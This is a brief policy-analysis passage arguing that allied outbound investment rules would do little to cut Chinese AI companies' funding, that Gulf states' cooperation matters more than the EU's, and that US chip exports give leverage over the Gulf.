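Allied rules would make competition among Western investors fairer, but they would do less to limit Chinese companies' funding, because those companies can often replace foreign money at home. The Gulf states' cooperation would matter more than the EU's in limiting that funding, because their state-backed funds are richer than most European venture firms and have already invested in Chinese AI. The US has leverage over the Gulf states because they want American chips for their data centres.
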